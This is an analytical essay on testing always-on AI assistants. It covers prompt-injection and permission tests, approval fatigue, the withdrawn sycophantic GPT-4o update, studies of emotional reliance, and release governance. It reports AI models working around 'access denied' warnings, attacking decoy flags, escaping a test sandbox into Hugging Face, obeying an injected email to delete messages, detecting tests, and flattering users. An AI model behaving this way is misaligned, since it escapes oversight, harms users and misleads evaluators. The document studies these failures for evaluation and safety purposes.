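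Human testers found problems that the automated email attacks did not. They posed as colleagues, marketplaces and other AI agents in realistic workspaces filled with invented data. Dots generally resisted hidden instructions and attachments, and every attempt to send data from a company address to a Gmail address failed. However, early tests revealed weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and retested selected scenarios, including some in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission. The changes fixed the problems in those scenarios.

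OpenAI launched dots with some known vulnerabilities, reasoning that the attacks usually took a lot of preparation, were hard to reproduce, and needed either a very permissive user or advanced techniques across several apps. The first two conditions limit casual attackers. The need for a permissive user is a weaker protection, because many people will want to tell an always-on assistant to "just deal with my inbox."

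### Permissions that change while the assistant works

A person can change their mind during a long task. OpenAI tested dots on 49 tasks in which something changed partway through, such as the user withdrawing permission. Dots passed 45, including all 17 in which a permission explicitly changed. The four failures involved some ambiguity about what the dot was allowed to do. Passing all 17 is encouraging but still compatible with a failure rate as high as 16%.

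In a harder test, the dot did a first task, five or ten related tasks, and then a final one. Its permissions often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and it had to work out the limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. For example, Rosa might let Juniper share a guest list with the florist for one wedding, but that doesn't mean it can share the next client's list.

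No run ended in severe harm. Moderate violations, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, appeared in 8.6% of runs with seven tasks and 19.7% of runs with twelve. If every task carried the same independent risk, the first figure would imply

1 − (1 − 0.086)^(12/7) ≈ 14%

for twelve tasks. The observed rate was higher, so mistakes may become more likely as earlier permissions pile up, though the difference could also be chance. Either way, a dot that works for months will handle far more than twelve tasks. More reasoning effort reduced violations in the longer runs.

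OpenAI simulated long periods by giving the model a deadline of up to a year, a clock and a way to wait. Longer deadlines made little difference. When GPT-6 Astra encountered a warning such as "access denied", it looked for a way around it in 17.2% of runs with a four-minute limit and 15.0% with a one-year limit. OpenAI cautioned that the model did less work in the one-year runs, which may explain the lower figure. Although the situations were mostly low-stakes and the test left out the other safeguards, about one run in six is a high rate for an unsupervised assistant.

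### How much the confirmation policy helps

OpenAI ran its workplace tests on GPT-6 Astra and older models with and without the confirmation policy. The tasks contained unclear instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
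|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy more than halved the older model's overall rate but hardly changed the newer one's. It still prevented about a third of GPT-6 Astra's unauthorized transactions. It did not reduce misdirected data, perhaps because a model doesn't ask for approval when it fails to detect a leak. Attaching the wrong spreadsheet is harder to identify as something that needs approval than making a payment, because it looks like any other attachment.

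These figures are for GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI adapted it for dots. OpenAI wrote a stricter set of cases and a custom policy for dots, and gave the policy higher priority among the model's instructions. The 0.84% rate counts only severe outcomes, so it isn't directly comparable with the 3.0% rate.

Auto-review is meant to catch actions that the dot fails to ask the user about. OpenAI tested it on 30 forbidden actions in each of six categories, including money, data disclosure and access to accounts. OpenAI created these cases by having GPT-6 Astra edit records of its employees' dots, for example by deleting the sentence in which a user gave permission. OpenAI also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how often Auto-review blocked normal work.

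The design is good because it measures both missed dangers and false alarms on realistic tasks, but 30 cases per category is a small sample. If Auto-review caught 27 of 30, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points. Auto-review did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorized an action, and only the user can settle some of those cases.

### Assistants from Anthropic and Google

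Anthropic and Google have made similar assistants for web browsers, and their descriptions show two other ways to divide the work between the model, the software and the user. Both descriptions are from 2025 and the products have changed since, so the descriptions are more useful for comparing designs than for ranking today's assistants.

*Piloting Claude for Chrome* (August 2025) describes Anthropic's pilot of a browser extension with 1,000 subscribers. Users chose which websites Claude could access, and Claude asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked whole categories of sites, including financial services. In 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack, prompt injections succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one early failure, Claude deleted a user's messages without asking because an email said this was necessary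 for security.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (December 2025) explains how Google would protect Gemini in its browser. A second model checks each action the assistant proposes. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so hidden text on the page can't reach it directly. Chrome also limits the assistant to websites related to the task and asks the user before purchases, payments, messages, logins with saved passwords and visits to banking or medical sites.

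| | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | Gemini in Chrome, December 2025 | Dots, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User must be present | On sensitive sites | For high-risk actions | For listed actions | Only to approve |
| Main limit on access | Blocked harmful sites | Permission for each site, blocked categories | Sites related to the task | Connected apps, allowed sites |
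| Second check on actions | Monitors and filters | Filters for suspicious content | Separate model that doesn't see the page | Auto-review |
| Published attack results | 5% to 33% succeeded in the visual browser | 11.2% succeeded | None in the announcement | No successes in the new email tests |

The percentages come from different attacks, so they can't be used to rank the products. ChatGPT agent's figures also leave out its other safeguards, while Claude's include them. Anthropic's result is still unusually informative for a launch announcement, because it shows how much the safeguards helped and how much risk remained.

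Google's idea of separating the checking model from the page is sound, but it can deprive the checker of useful context. A checker that receives only "send the file to this address" can detect that the user never mentioned the address, but it may lack the information that the user's accountant has moved to a new firm. A developer should test such a checker on unexpected but legitimate actions as well as attacks.

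### Approvals without reading

Every one of these products asks the user to approve some actions, and the approval only helps if the user reads it. The share of dangerous actions that users catch is roughly

share caught = share the assistant asks about × share the user reads and understands

ChatGPT agent's 100% recall on financial transactions measures only whether the agent asks for confirmation, not whether the user reads the request. A user who reads one confirmation in ten catches at most a tenth of the bad payments.

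OpenAI saw this problem among users of its coding tool, Codex. According to Claw Times, frequent approval requests led users to approve actions they didn't understand, write rules that allowed whole groups of commands, or switch off the restrictions. This evidence is first-hand, but it doesn't include how often these things happened, and OpenAI used it to introduce an alternative.

There is better data on how people respond to browser warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate but only 33% of Firefox's. They clicked through fewer than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings in either browser. Whether people dismiss a warning therefore depends heavily on its design and subject. But these users saw warnings only occasionally,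 while an assistant may ask for approval many times a day, and nearly every request will be harmless.

A person can catch more of an assistant's mistakes when it asks for approval less often. Suppose Juniper asks Rosa to approve 20 actions a day, or 7,300 a year, and about seven of them are wrong. If she reads one request in ten, she will catch fewer than one of the seven mistakes on average. Suppose instead that Juniper asks only about the two riskiest actions each day, that these include five of the seven mistakes, and that Rosa reads half of the requests. She will then catch two or three. Juniper will make the other two mistakes without asking, so the gain depends on choosing the right actions to ask about.

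*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent in OpenAI's Codex that approves or denies actions that would leave the tool's closed workspace. With this agent in place, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in its manual mode. The agent approves around 99% of the actions it reviews.

A reviewer who approves 99% of actions may be careful or may be clicking "yes" without looking, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. A developer can tell which by planting bad actions, as OpenAI did for Auto-review on dots. The same test could work on people. In a trial with consenting volunteers, some confirmations would contain a wrong amount or a strange recipient, and the software would cancel the action if the volunteer approved it. Comparing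 the share caught in the first week with the share caught in the fourth would show whether people were getting careless.

Replacing people with a reviewing model changes the kind of mistakes made in review. Rosa may miss a bad payment because she is tired, while another user catches the same one. A model with a blind spot for that payment will miss it for every user, and an attacker who discovers the blind spot can use it repeatedly. But a model doesn't get bored, and a developer can test it on thousands of cases before release.

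Confirmations are probably best used for the few questions a program can't answer. Auto-review can detect that a dot is about to delete a folder, but not whether Rosa still wants it. A good confirmation would contain only that question, with the folder's name and the consequence of deleting it clearly shown.

Who controls the approval setting also matters. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that its workspace agents, which teams share, need human approval by default for actions that change something, but that an agent's author can alter this. An author who finds the approvals annoying could therefore relax them for an agent that edits other people's files. As with content filters, reviewers should test the loosest setting.

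### When the test itself causes harm

A tester who wants realistic results may let an assistant use the live internet, where its mistakes affect people who never agreed to take part. Even a closed test environment can fail. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from one and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said the incident centred on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises.

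OpenAI then built a test for the same behavior, using hacking exercises in which a model proves that it has broken in by retrieving a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI took some of the hardest exercises and put a second flag in the surrounding test software, which the model was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards and at maximum reasoning effort, mounted a substantial attack on these decoys in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, though OpenAI warned that a test with two planted targets provides limited evidence about other tasks.

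After the incident, OpenAI also put strict controls on training and evaluations. Its internal monitoring of Astra now alerts people who can stop the work. A fast alert matters because a tester may not be able to take back a message or payment an assistant has sent to an outsider.

Keeping an assistant offline during tests avoids much of this risk but can make the tests less realistic. A copy of a website may lack the login problems, pop-ups and sudden changes that disrupt an assistant on the real one. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. OpenAI's tests of dots used simulated inboxes and invented data, and its test of messages from unknown agents used a message board stored on the test computer, with no internet connection.

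A developer can start with such copies and then connect the assistant to real services through accounts that the testers own, so that every email goes to a tester and every payment comes from a test card. If a test needs other live sites, the testers can set up the network so that the assistant can read pages but can't submit forms, upload files or make purchases. These limits have to be enforced outside the model, because working around restrictions is one of the behaviours under test. The testers also need to log every outgoing request and have someone read the log the same day.

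## Testing effects on people who use an assistant for months

An assistant can handle memory and actions safely and still be bad for the person who uses it. Suppose Rosa asks Juniper every week about her plan to open a second kitchen. Each answer is friendly and slightly more encouraging than her finances justify, and none would fail a safety test on its own. After six months she signs a lease. By then she may have stopped discussing money with her brother, who used to argue with her about it.

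### Why one conversation is not enough

A tester can easily miss flattery, or sycophancy, in a single answer because spotting it requires knowing how good the user's idea is. Emotional reliance is a pattern that forms over time. A long talk with a chatbot on one bad night is probably harmless, but the same talk every night instead of seeing friends may not be. A delusion can grow over many replies that each accept a little more of what the user said before. Someone who relies on the assistant's judgement instead of their own may get good advice every time, so a tester who grades the answers will find nothing wrong.

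*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) warns that harm from repeated use may not occur within any one conversation, and that a researcher may not be able to detect it from the conversations alone. The user's mood also affects what they ask, and the answers affect their mood, so it is hard to tell whether the assistant is causing a change in mood or responding to one.

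Memory can make this worse. Without it, the assistant in a new conversation hasn't heard the user's theory before and might question it. With memory, the assistant starts from what the user already believes, and in PersistBench most models distorted objective answers to fit such beliefs. But memory can also help an assistant notice that someone has been saying for three weeks that they aren't sleeping. OpenAI has tested GPT-6 Astra with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations about self-harm or violence.

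Lawsuits have raised the same concern. A teenager's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 after his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him for months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release* reported that OpenAI denied responsibility in a wrongful-death suit over a US teenager, saying ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help.

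### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began giving them an updated GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see the model was behaving badly, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

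The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). VentureBeat (2025) mentioned widespread reports that the model supported outright delusions.

When OpenAI trains its chat models with reinforcement learning, it scores each answer by combining several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

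An invented example shows how this can happen. Let w be the weight on user approval:

score = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user approval

Suppose an honest answer about Rosa's second kitchen gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of w = 0.2, the honest answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.58. At w = 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. Changing the weight alone reverses the ranking, at about w = 0.43.

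The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI thought that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that several together may have contributed to the flattery. A developer therefore has to test the combined update as well as each change. OpenAI had seen memory worsen the effects of flattery in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory increased flattery broadly.

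Most of the checks before release looked good. Offline tests, which a developer runs without real users, covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users and with high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried the new model seemed to like it.

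Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while, but its launch process didn't test for sycophancy or incorporate the company's research on emotional reliance. OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

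A short trial is a poor way to catch flattery because users rate an answer before they have seen its consequences. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the GPT-4o update contradicted the company's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave. Those rules already had a section against sycophancy, but OpenAI had no launch test to enforce it.

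After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would:

- treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even if it can't measure them well and the A/B test looks good
- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process
- sometimes let volunteers try a model and give direct feedback before release
- give more weight to expert testers' impressions
- announce small updates too, with their known limitations

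These rules address what went wrong, but the one about expert impressions will be hard to apply, because OpenAI would release very little if every vague complaint blocked a release. When testers say something seems "slightly off", it would be better to delay the launch for a few days while someone finds out what they are reacting to and writes a test for it.

OpenAI also noticed this failure quickly because the flattery was blatant. Two days of monitoring would not have caught a model that took three months to make people more dependent on it.

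### A four-week trial with 981 people

A month before the withdrawal, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of how ChatGPT affects its users. The first, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial. The researchers gave participants ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o and asked them to use the accounts for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study.

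The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. The nine resulting groups averaged 109 people each. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic (excessive or compulsive) use.

The differences between groups were small. After adjusting for time spent, people using the neutral voice scored 0.07 points lower on a 1-to-5 scale of emotional dependence than people using text, and people using the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower. People assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than people who could talk about anything.

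Time spent with the chatbot had a clearer relationship with the outcomes. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on it. Heavy users assigned non-personal conversations were more dependent than those who could choose their topics. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people may come to rely on a chatbot for decisions more than for comfort. A test that checks only for emotional language would miss these people.

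### What the trial can show about cause

The researchers assigned voice and topic at random, so the trial can support causal claims about them. Participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, so the trial can't show that heavy use made people lonelier. Lonely people may have used it more. In Phang and colleagues' analysis of the same trial, people with less social contact at the start spent slightly more time with ChatGPT (a correlation of −0.09). Longer use was more strongly correlated with a decline in social contact (−0.217), but this accounts for only about 5% of the variation between people.

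People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes of use a day and those with text 4.4, so the choice of voice affected how long people used the assistant. Holding time equal removes the part of the voice's effect that comes from longer use, which a developer deciding whether to release an engaging voice would want to include.

On average, loneliness and social contact both fell slightly over the four weeks. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the cause could have been ChatGPT, the holidays or the time of year. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so they missed any change during that week. 61% of the people they recruited didn't finish, which would bias the results if the chatbot had affected those people differently.

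The trial also provides little evidence about assistants with memory, because memory was on for everyone and there was no comparison group. Phang and colleagues say that if they repeated the study, they would like to require some people to personalise the chatbot or forbid them from doing so.

### Three million conversations

In the second study, Phang and colleagues analysed how people used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in real life. Automatic classifiers searched more than 3 million conversations for signs such as a user seeking support or the model using a pet name. No researcher read the conversations. The team compared a random sample of users with power users, who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

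Most of the roughly 6,000 power users in the detailed analysis rarely or never showed any given sign. A small number showed the signs in more than half of their conversations. Over about three months, most power users stayed level or showed fewer signs, and a few showed steadily more. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model or something else, such as a bereavement, had caused those increases.

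The team also received 4,076 survey replies. Users who called ChatGPT a friend tended to show more emotional signs in their conversations, which suggests that the classifiers were measuring something real. But people chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

Both studies suggest that averages are a poor guide, because the worrying patterns appear in a small minority of users. Suppose a feature makes 1% of users much more dependent. In a group of 109, about one person would be affected, and there would be a one-in-three chance that nobody was (0.99^109). If one person's dependence score rose by two points, the group average would rise by only about 0.02.

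### What OpenAI measures now

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for new models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI had reported 500 million weekly users that April, and 0.15% of them would be 750,000 people.

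OpenAI cautioned that these estimates could change materially, because rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose 700 in a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would flag about 1,560 people, more than twice the true number.

In automated scoring of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the updated GPT-5 gave the desired kind of answer 97% of the time, up from 50% for the August version. Clinicians who rated such conversations found 42% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, which is a smaller improvement, but over a different model. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the sensitive topics, so the 97% score shows that the model follows OpenAI's policy but doesn't show that nearly every clinician would approve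 of its answers.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user prefers talking to AI over people, and the model encourages human contact but ends by asking what makes talking to it feel easier or better. Platformer objected that this question invites the user to continue the conversation and compliment the chatbot. A therapist might disagree and defend the question as a way to find out what the person is missing elsewhere.

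OpenAI says its earlier tests were typically very long conversations that already contained bad answers from older models. In its newer tests, a simulated user responds to whatever the model says, so the conversation can develop in different directions. The score is the share of all the model's messages, not just the last one, that follow policy, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

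The most informative results are in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August.

| Messages that followed policy | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

OpenAI considered only the decline on self-harm statistically significant for Sol, although the share of bad messages for emotional reliance rose from 1.1% to 3.9%. A test that can't distinguish that increase from chance probably needs more conversations. A small difference per message also adds up over a conversation. If mistakes were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 20% chance of at least one bad reply at the old rate and 55% at the new one. Real users would see far fewer bad replies, since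 OpenAI chose situations in which its models tended to fail.

OpenAI still released the models, partly because it had seen no increase in bad answers on these subjects in its live experiments. This reasoning was sounder than in April 2025, because OpenAI looked for bad answers directly instead of asking whether users liked the model. But a live experiment may include too few people in serious trouble to reveal a change. OpenAI said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

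In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three categories. Its appendix on dots describes many tests of long-running work but lists none for emotional reliance or long-term effects on users. The tests with simulated deadlines of up to a year checked whether the model would stay within its limits, rather than how using a dot for a year affects a person.

### Simulating a long relationship

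A reviewer can reuse the simulated users from the memory tests, give them different personalities and problems, and run each through hundreds of conversations. Some would have a mistaken belief that grows, and others would gradually mention their friends less. The reviewer periodically asks the assistant the same question from the user's account and from a new one. If Juniper approves of the second kitchen after 100 conversations but a fresh copy with the same accounts advises against it, the history has changed its judgement.

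The runs with memory off can serve as a comparison here too, as long as the judges don't know which version wrote each answer. Some differences will be legitimate, because an assistant that knows Rosa well should give her more specific advice.

Testing with simulated users is quick and puts nobody at risk. It works well for detecting flattery and reinforced delusions because both appear in what the assistant says. It works less well for reliance. A simulated user may say that it has stopped seeing friends, but only because the tester wrote that or another model generated it. The tests can show how an assistant treats someone who is becoming dependent, but they can't measure how many people it would make dependent.

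One simulation before launch may not be enough if the assistant keeps learning afterwards. In their survey of agents that learn from use, Chen and colleagues therefore recommend repeated measurements.

### Trials with real people

A staged trial can measure effects on people directly. The developer randomly assigns volunteers to use an assistant with a feature such as memory, the same assistant without it, or no assistant. It measures everyone before the trial, several times during it, and again after it ends. The developer can't sensibly force people to use a chatbot for hours, but it can randomly give some of them daily limits or reminders to take breaks. If those people use the chatbot less and become less lonely, that is evidence that heavy use contributes to loneliness.

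Such a trial can also test whether people start to rely on the assistant's judgement instead of their own. Researchers can plant mistakes in the assistant's advice, as they can in its confirmations, and compare how many the volunteers catch in the first month and the third.

Trials are expensive, though, because they need many participants. Fang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.73 for emotional dependence. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.1 points, a trial would need about 840 people per group still taking part at the end, or fewer if the researchers adjusted for each person's starting score. If people dropped out at the same rate as in the 2025 trial, the researchers would have to recruit nearly 2,200 per group. Studies of rare harms need far more people. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of heightened attachment, so a study would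 need about 200,000 ordinary users to include 300 who do.

A six-month trial would probably end after the developer had replaced the model being tested. ChatGPT's default model, for example, changed several times between May and August 2026. The developer can reduce this problem by studying a feature that stays much the same across models, such as memory, and by extending access in stages while the follow-up continues. It could let 10,000 people use the feature in the first month and expand only if the early results are acceptable. Harms that take a year to appear would still reach many users before anyone had measured them.

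### Vulnerable people and minors

Researchers can study far fewer people if they recruit those most likely to be affected. In the 2025 trial, people who had used companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners, ended up more dependent on ChatGPT. But the participants were 40 years old on average, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot, so the trial provides little evidence about teenagers or isolated people who already treat a chatbot as a friend.

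It would be wrong to give a suicidal person or a lonely 14-year-old an assistant to see whether it harms them. Researchers can instead follow people who already use one, with their consent and with clinicians who can step in. For minors, they also need a parent's permission, which probably excludes some of the teenagers at greatest risk. Studying existing users again leaves open whether the reliance or the loneliness came first.

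The August system card included OpenAI's first separate scores for users under 18. On difficult cases, 92.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers met the standard for emotional reliance and 80.8% met the standard for eating disorders. The following month, OpenAI reported gains for GPT-6 Astra in all six of its categories for minors. OpenAI ran those tests with its protections for minors switched on, so they don't cover a 15-year-old whom ChatGPT takes for an adult. A reviewer should also run the same cases with adult settings.

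### Whether reliance is itself a harm

One view is that reliance is harmless unless it leads to something worse. People rely on glasses, accountants and their spouses, and an assistant that nobody relied on would be useless. If Rosa lets Juniper track her certificates, she has more time for cooking or for her daughter. A chatbot may also be the best company available to a housebound person. Fang and colleagues cite research in which deeply involved online gamers did better than lonely people who played more casually, so heavy use by itself is a weak sign of harm. On this view, a developer that discourages reliance is overriding an adult's choice about how to live.

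The other view is that reliance does damage before anything visibly goes wrong. Someone who stops practising a skill or seeing friends is worse off even if the assistant works perfectly, and may find it hard to regain the skill or the friendships. They also come to depend on a company that can change the assistant's personality overnight, as OpenAI did twice in one week in April 2025. In Phang and colleagues' survey, power users reported slightly more distress than others at changes to the model. A company that earns money from frequent use also has a reason to call a pattern of use healthy when an outsider might not.

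OpenAI's definition falls between these positions. OpenAI counts attachment as concerning when it is exclusive and comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, and sets stricter limits for minors. This is reasonable for emotional reliance, but it doesn't clearly cover someone who has plenty of friends yet no longer makes a decision without asking an assistant.

People who use an assistant for months still need to manage when it is wrong or unavailable. To test how well they do, a reviewer can have volunteers use the assistant for three months, then go without it for a week, and compare them with people who never had it.

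## Deciding on release and watching the feature afterwards

If Juniper's developer wants to add memory, email access and background work in one release, each feature needs its own written approval because they fail in different ways. In the 2022 dispute over GPT-4, OpenAI's board reportedly heard that a committee had approved three enhancements when it had approved only one.

### What the decision-maker needs to see

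A one-page record could prevent that kind of confusion. The results in this one are invented.

| | Memory | Email access | Background work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Model, memory manager and search as of 1 September | Model, filters and confirmation policy as of 1 September | Model and confirmation policy as of 1 September |
| Conditions assumed | One person per account | Payments switched off | Read-only access to accounts |
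| Result | Harmful entry for 2 of 300 simulated users | No data theft in 300 simulated inboxes | Exceeded its permission in 6 of 50 runs |
| Range compatible with the result | 0.1% to 2.4% | 0% to 1% | 5% to 24% |
| Known failure | Keeps some outdated notes | Confuses contacts with similar names | Treats an old approval as still valid |
| Decision | Approved for 10,000 users | Approved without payments | Refused |
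| Next review | 1 December | 1 December | After a fix and a new test |

The ranges matter as much as the results. Based on the memory result, anywhere from about 10 to 240 of 10,000 users could end up with a harmful entry. If the developer would accept 10 but not 240, it should test more before deciding.

The version has to be exact because developers keep changing a model while others test it. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening (presumably the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders). SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full set of safeguards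 had refused throughout, so anyone who tested only the finished product would have missed the fault.

Some uncertainty doesn't show up in a statistical range. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 8.83% of them, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI also corrected some of Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing them because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly. The record should therefore name someone who will reopen the decision if a number changes.

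### The complaint about GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, with a system card that covered only Thinking. Mahajan and a co-author (2026) complained in *the current sota model was released without safety evals* that Pro had no public safety evaluations of its own, even though it was probably the best model in the world for several dangerous tasks. They had noticed the same problem with an earlier Pro model after accidentally spending $6,000 testing it on biology. They considered a catastrophe highly unlikely, largely because of OpenAI's other safeguards, but thought the release set a bad precedent.

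A commenter replied that Pro probably uses the same weights as Thinking, with software that produces several lines of reasoning and picks the best. OpenAI had given this reason in 2025 for not repeating most of the tests on GPT-5's Pro setting, calling the ordinary model's results "strong proxies". Mahajan and the co-author corrected their post but still recommended that outsiders test such systems soon after release.

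I think the correction weakens the complaint but doesn't answer it. If a model solves a task 30% of the time, eight independent attempts will include at least one success 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸). Software that always recognized the right answer would therefore raise the success rate from 30% to 94% without changing the weights. The ordinary model's result is then a good substitute only when it is far below the danger level. OpenAI seems to accept this, because it ran biology tests on GPT-5's Pro setting when the model was close to a threshold. According to 4o4 AI, a website that summarized the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI now tests Pro separately "in certain cases" where the setting could materially change the risk.

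Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had argued more modestly about o3-pro that if OpenAI skips a full assessment because the old one is close enough, it should say so. That would take one line in the record. OpenAI does document some smaller changes. For example, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a separate safety card for an October update to two existing models.

### Who advises, who decides and who can overrule

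At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a person he designates then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI is rewriting that framework, so the arrangement may change.

OpenAI published a record of the first two steps for dots. According to the record, an internal safeguards report informed the advisory group's recommendation and the leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The record includes no names, date, conditions or dissenting views. It is still a clear approval of a named assistant feature, which the directors couldn't find for two of the GPT-4 enhancements.

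The board acts through its Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, reported that the committee had four members and the authority to halt a release. Kolter described this power slightly more weakly, as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether the committee had ever used it. Altman, the chief executive, had left the committee the year before, so he was no longer helping to review his own decisions.

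California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure in October 2025. OpenAI also promised that safety decisions would come before financial ones. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien that the commitments could be "a really big deal" or just "the words on paper". The committee's secrecy makes it hard to tell which. It would help if the committee published a year of figures on how many releases it reviewed and delayed, which wouldn't reveal anything about unreleased products.

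Anthropic's May 2025 policy gave the final decision jointly to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Before going ahead, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors. Anthropic has since built the policy around regular risk reports. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic also dropped a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, which leaves more to the judgement of whoever decides. In August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

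The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework named the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council and a Google compliance council as bodies that could approve a plan for a model near a danger level. It didn't explain what would happen if they disagreed.

All three arrangements deal mainly with severe risks, so a team that adds memory to an assistant may never reach these people. The simplest remedy would be launch software that keeps a feature off until someone enters the approval.

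### Choices between yes and no

A developer can release a feature to a small group first. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to some organizations on the first day and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A few days are enough to notice an obvious fault, but a false memory may take a month to cause trouble.

The size of the first group also limits what the developer can learn. For a harm that affects one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has less than a 10% chance of including a case. A trial with 30,000 users has a 95% chance, but someone still has to notice the case and report it. The developer can therefore start with 1,000 users to limit the damage from common faults, then expand in steps to look for rarer ones.

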